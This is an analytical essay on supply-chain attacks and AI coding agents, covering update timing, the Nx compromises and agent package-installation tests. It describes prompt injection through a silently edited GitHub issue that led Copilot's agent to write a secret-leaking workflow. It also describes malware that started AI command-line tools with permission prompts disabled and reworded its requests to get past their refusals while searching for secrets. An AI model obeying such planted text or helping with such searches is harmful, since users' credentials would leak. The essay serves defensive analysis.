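If machines install new releases without a waiting period, changing how often they update only trades the risk of receiving a malicious release against the risk of getting fixes late. If a malicious release is live for *w* hours and machines update every *T* hours, with *w* smaller than *T*, the chance of receiving it is *w/T* and the average delay for a fix is *T/2*. Their product is always *w/2*, so updating 30 times less often divides the chance by 30 and multiplies the delay by 30.

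This relation no longer holds with a three-day wait. Daily updates with the wait result in no infections, compared with 8 for monthly updates without it, and deliver fixes after 3.5 days instead of 15. If the host program exempts security fixes from the wait, their delay returns to 12 hours.

The figures are based on the assumptions that each update takes the newest version the rules allow, that the removal reaches everyone at once, and that the malicious release is discovered after 6 hours no matter how many people have it. The last assumption makes slow updates look safer than they are. If discovery depended on 250 people receiving the malware, monthly updaters would take seven and a half days to reach that number, and just as many of them would be infected as daily updaters. The wait also helps only if someone finds the malware in time. If the release had stayed up for four days, all 1,000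 daily updaters would have received it on the fourth day, when the wait expired.

The Nx Console compromise provides a rough check of the formula. The malicious version was on Microsoft's marketplace for about 17 minutes. With 2.2 million installations and one update check a day, the formula predicts about 26,000 infections. Nx counted around 6,000 activations of the malicious version, and one machine could account for several. Many recorded installations are presumably no longer in use, and editors' update checks aren't spread evenly over the day.

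Microsoft counted only 28 installs, but Hsu suggests that this number may leave out updates to existing copies. If so, nearly everyone affected got the malware through an automatic update, which would support the claim that automation spreads a malicious release faster.

Build servers make the effect stronger. A server that runs 40 jobs a day and installs the newest version of the plugin for each one would run about ten jobs during the 6 hours, so it would almost certainly install the malware. Installing from a lockfile would avoid this, however many jobs the server ran.

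### Restricted and privileged runs on GitHub

Developers' laptops hold valuable credentials too. StepSecurity (2026) reports that attackers took about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories after a poisoned editor extension, which GitHub did not name, compromised one employee's device. Code can therefore run near credentials without automation, and whoever designs an automated job can decide which credentials it gets. Two of GitHub's own services differ greatly in the credentials they give automated jobs.

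Adnan Khan's *Copilot or Coconspirator*, a post about a flaw in Copilot's coding agent, compares the agent with Dependabot, an older tool that opens pull requests for dependency updates without a person. GitHub released the Copilot agent in May 2025. When a maintainer assigns it an issue (a bug report or feature request), it writes the code and opens a pull request. Khan explains that workflows Dependabot triggers get a read-only token and a separate set of secrets, because an update brings in outside code that may be hostile. GitHub ran Copilot's workflows with the project's normal privileges and relied on a person to approve each run.

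Khan found a way to run a malicious workflow without that person's approval. The attacker writes a harmless feature request and waits for a maintainer to assign it to Copilot. Within seconds of the assignment, the attacker adds an instruction to the request, then restores the original text and deletes the record of the edit. Copilot reads the altered version and adds a workflow that passes the project's secrets to the attacker's code. The approval rule covered only runs that Copilot triggered, so the attacker could start the new workflow by opening a pull request from their own account.

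GitHub accepted the report, rated it high severity and paid a bounty. Within two days it closed the route for starting the workflow, and in July 2025 it stopped the late edits. Khan stresses the difference between text that most people would not check and text that nobody could have checked. In this case, the request changed after the maintainer had reviewed it properly.

GitHub gave Dependabot, which handles strangers' code, narrower privileges than Copilot, which handled strangers' text. That would be sensible for a conventional program, but an agent can turn text into code, and Copilot could write the workflow files that decide which secrets a job receives. If GitHub had run workflows from Copilot's branches with the same restrictions as Dependabot's, the hidden instruction might still have worked, but the resulting job would have had much less to steal.

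Khan also expects developers to tire of approving Copilot's runs and write programs that approve them automatically. The last human check would then be the maintainer's reading of the original request.

### The August 2025 attack on Nx

An earlier attack on Nx, known as s1ngularity, is often cited as proof that AI agents make source compromise worse. On 26 August 2025, attackers exploited a flaw in one of Nx's GitHub workflows and stole its npm publishing token. Strumpflohner (2025), in *S1ngularity*, reports that malicious versions of Nx packages were available for four hours. Their install script searched each machine for credentials and uploaded them to public repositories in the victims' GitHub accounts.

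Some people received the malware without asking for an update. According to isotope13's *Nx Build "s1ngularity" Supply Chain Attack*, certain versions of the Nx Console extension automatically ran the latest Nx release while the malicious release was live.

The script also looked for the command-line AI tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the tool with permission prompts disabled and asked it to list files that might contain secrets or cryptocurrency wallets. The script could do this because it ran under the user's account, where the tools were already logged in.

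*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, measured how well this worked using data from more than 1,000 victims. About half of the victims had at least one of the tools. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Gemini's default limits on which folders it could search stopped almost a quarter of its attempts. In many other cases, the tool searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The AI tools led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases, and the roughly 20,000 files taken this way contained fewer than 100 different working secrets.

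Ordinary code did most of the damage. The attack leaked secrets from more than 1,700 users, including at least a GitHub token from each, and the attackers later used such tokens to make over 6,700 private repositories public. Wiz says in *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* that the attackers could have made the file search more reliable by writing and testing it in advance. It suspects they used AI mainly for novelty.

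The attackers tried to persuade the models, rewriting their request at least twice. One version claimed to come from an authorised penetration test, which Wiz links to more refusals. Using a model therefore sometimes hindered the attackers, since a file-search command never refuses. That would change if models became easier to persuade or if attackers gave them work that fixed code cannot do. In August 2025 the main danger was that any program the user ran could reach the user's tokens.

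### Agents that install packages

An agent that sets up a project follows instructions in files that strangers may have written. To test what happens when those files are wrong, Bagmar and Saraf built Python projects with ordinary-looking documentation, each containing one trap, and asked agents to read the files and install the dependencies. They tested nine pairings of four agent programs and seven models, and counted a trap as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installing anything.

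| Trap in the project's files | Caught before installation, all pairings |
|---|---|
| An obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 runs |
| A plausible variant, such as "azurecore" for "azure-core" | 217 of 270 |
| An untrusted registry at a web address | 30 of 90 |
| An untrusted registry on the same machine | 17 of 90 |
| A version with a publicly known vulnerability | 0 of 270 |
| An error message recommending an unrelated package | 90 of 90 |

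The agents recognised wrong names much better than wrong sources. Bagmar and Saraf suspect this is because security advisories in the training data often mention misspelled packages, while an extra registry is a routine setting in many companies. However, the models could detect more than they did during installation. When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review what it had just installed, it identified the malicious package in all ten runs, but by then the code had already executed.

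The same model could also behave differently in different host programs. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the local registry in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code but only 9 of 30 in Copilot's command-line program. Sonnet caught the registry at a web address in none of 10 runs in Claude Code but in all 10 in Copilot. To judge this risk, an agent's maker therefore needs to test each combination of model and host program, even if newer models do better.

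Models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register a package under such a name and wait for someone to install it. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist when the model named them, and all five models invented the same 104 names. Within six months, real packages appeared under about 1% of all the invented names, and at least one of those packages was malicious.

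Churilov did not test agents, which can look up a package name before using it. In Bagmar and Saraf's control test, all seven models worked out the right package for a project whose documentation didn't name one. But looking up a name doesn't help once an attacker has registered it, because the package then exists.

One invented package name did reach agents' instructions. In January 2026, *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, by Eriksen of the security vendor Aikido, described "react-codeshift", a blend of two real packages' names. It first appeared in a batch of 47 machine-written agent skills and spread, mostly through direct copies, to 237 repositories. Eriksen registered the name with an empty package, which then got one to four downloads a day. He attributes these to agents following the skills, which is plausible, although download counts don't identify who is downloading.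 The tool that fetches such packages normally asks for confirmation first, but Eriksen expects that an agent, like most people, would agree.

Attackers can steer which packages a coding agent chooses instead of waiting for the model to make a mistake. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) demonstrates this with a malicious skill. The news site Forkast describes a related attack, HalluSquatting, which researchers used to run harmless test code through Cursor, Copilot, Gemini CLI and several other agents.

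Agents also choose outdated releases, which may lack security fixes. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 programming tasks that needed a package but didn't name one. Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of the valid runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Both declared outdated versions every time they wrote a GitHub workflow, where they typed version numbers from memory. They never did this for npm or PyPI packages, mostly because they used commands that fetch the latest version. An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and the agents chose some for compatibility.

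These experiments support the claim that text can steer an agent into installing the wrong software. The attacker doesn't need to control a package the user already trusts, and only has to write somewhere an agent will read. The attacks therefore don't quite match the definition of source compromise. In Bagmar and Saraf's tests, the agent trusts a new source that its user never chose.

### What automation does better

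A program can check every package against its hash equally reliably at any hour, but no one can compare hashes by eye across hundreds of dependencies. People also approve by habit, as Anthropic's experiment showed. Defenders of automation can fairly argue that if a person supervised the run instead, that person would usually be tired rather than attentive.

The agent experiments include evidence for this. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a program of about 400 lines that inspects each install command before it runs, checking the package's name, age, source and known vulnerabilities. It caught 10 of the 11 traps it was designed for, including the vulnerable versions that every agent had installed. The one it missed was the misleading error message, which every agent had caught. This was an easy test, because Bagmar and Saraf had built the program for those traps. The program flagged only 5 of the 1,000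 most popular Python packages. Some ways of installing packages would bypass it.

Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, blocks an agent from declaring an outdated version and names the release to use instead. With YUL, the agents ended on the latest release in 93% and 96% of the runs where they had first chosen an old one. But as the worked example shows, while a malicious release is the newest version, YUL would reject the safe older one and direct the agent to the malware. A better rule would require the newest release that is at least three days old, with an exception for known security fixes.

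Automated rules can also fail without anyone noticing. The project in which the Nx contributor installed the TanStack malware had a seven-day waiting period for new releases, which would have blocked the malicious one, then 77 minutes old. But the project specified pnpm 10.14, which ignored the setting without warning because pnpm supports it only from version 10.16. Plugin4Shell was similar, in that agents reported a pin they had not enforced. A careless person still catches some attacks, but a broken rule misses all of them until somebody tests it. Once repaired, the rule works on every later run.

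A disposable sandbox, such as a virtual machine that the operator deletes after a build job, prevents malware from remaining on the machine. The Nx Console malware installed a hidden program that restarted with the computer, which would have been useless in such a sandbox. But malware can steal a token in seconds, and the token still works after the machine is deleted. Findy therefore pairs isolation with credentials that grant limited access, and advises teams to let an agent act without approval only if the run is isolated and someone will inspect the result before sharing it.

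### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have given the same malicious packages to both people working by hand and unattended agents. Bagmar and Saraf say they had no human control group, so their results show how often agents fail but not whether people would have done better. They cite other research suggesting that people also miss untrusted sources and vulnerable versions.

The closest evidence comes from *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026), which examined 117,062 dependency changes in pull requests by agents and people in real projects. When agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with a known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. A patched version was available for about 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. Over all their changes, agents introduced 98 more vulnerable dependencies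 than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced.

Singla and colleagues caution that people and agents may have had different tasks. People may more often open a pull request to repair a vulnerability, which would improve their balance even if they were no more careful. The comparison also covers known vulnerabilities rather than malware, and it may not apply to unattended agents, since a person may have supervised the agents that wrote the code.

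Agents may not face the choice often. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent-written pull requests added a new dependency. That is hard to reconcile with Singla and colleagues' data, in which 45% of more than 53,000 dependency changes by agents were additions. A few large pull requests may account for many of these additions, or the two studies may count additions differently.

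A useful experiment would give developers and agents the same repositories and credentials, and measure how many in each group stop before harmful code runs. It would also need a third group, made up of unattended agents with hash checks, a waiting period and a restricted account, because this is the setup defenders of automation have in mind.

### Which element carries the risk

Without that experiment, the cases still allow a rougher test, which is to ask what would have changed if one element had been different.

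| Case | A person reviewing the step | A three-day wait | No valuable credentials in reach | A model that ignores planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustFall on a build server | Helps, if they read the MCP configuration first | No effect: the code arrives in a branch | Nothing worth stealing | No effect: the server starts before the model acts |
| Copilot's coding agent, 2025 | Helps only if they see the new workflow before it runs | No effect | Nothing worth stealing | Prevents it |
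| Nx packages, August 2025 | Unlikely to help: the name and source were genuine | Prevents it | Nothing worth stealing | Little effect: ordinary code took most secrets |
| Nx Console, May 2026 | Unlikely to help users, but a maintainer caught it | Prevents it | Nothing worth stealing | No effect: the malware did not depend on one |
| Agents and untrusted registries | Unknown | Little effect: the attacker can publish early | Nothing worth stealing | Prevents it |

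Most of the risk comes from privilege, because it is the only element that matters in every row. It is also the element that designers of automation control most directly. A job that only tests code rarely needs the right to publish it, and an operator can split the two tasks into separate jobs more easily than a developer can isolate them on one laptop. Removing credentials doesn't prevent every harm. A compromised build can still put malicious code into its own output, so the job that publishes needs its own check.

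Persuadability comes next. It lets people who control no trusted source use whatever privileges the agent has, as Khan did with a feature request. A waiting period removes most of the danger of speed and keeps most of the benefit, so speed is a smaller problem than it first appears. Losing human review matters greatly where a person's approval was the only safeguard, as in TrustFall and Copilot, but rather little where that person would have approved anyway.

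The argument's conclusion therefore holds in a limited form. A threat model that relies on someone answering a prompt doesn't carry over to unattended runs. The software's maker has to specify what replaces the answer, such as a rule that the agent starts only the MCP servers an administrator has listed outside the repository. For the formatting plugin, a scheduled job that runs a reviewed, pinned version and can access only one project's source files would be safer than any of the 1,000 laptops. The same job would be more dangerous than most of them if it ran the latest release and had a publishing token.
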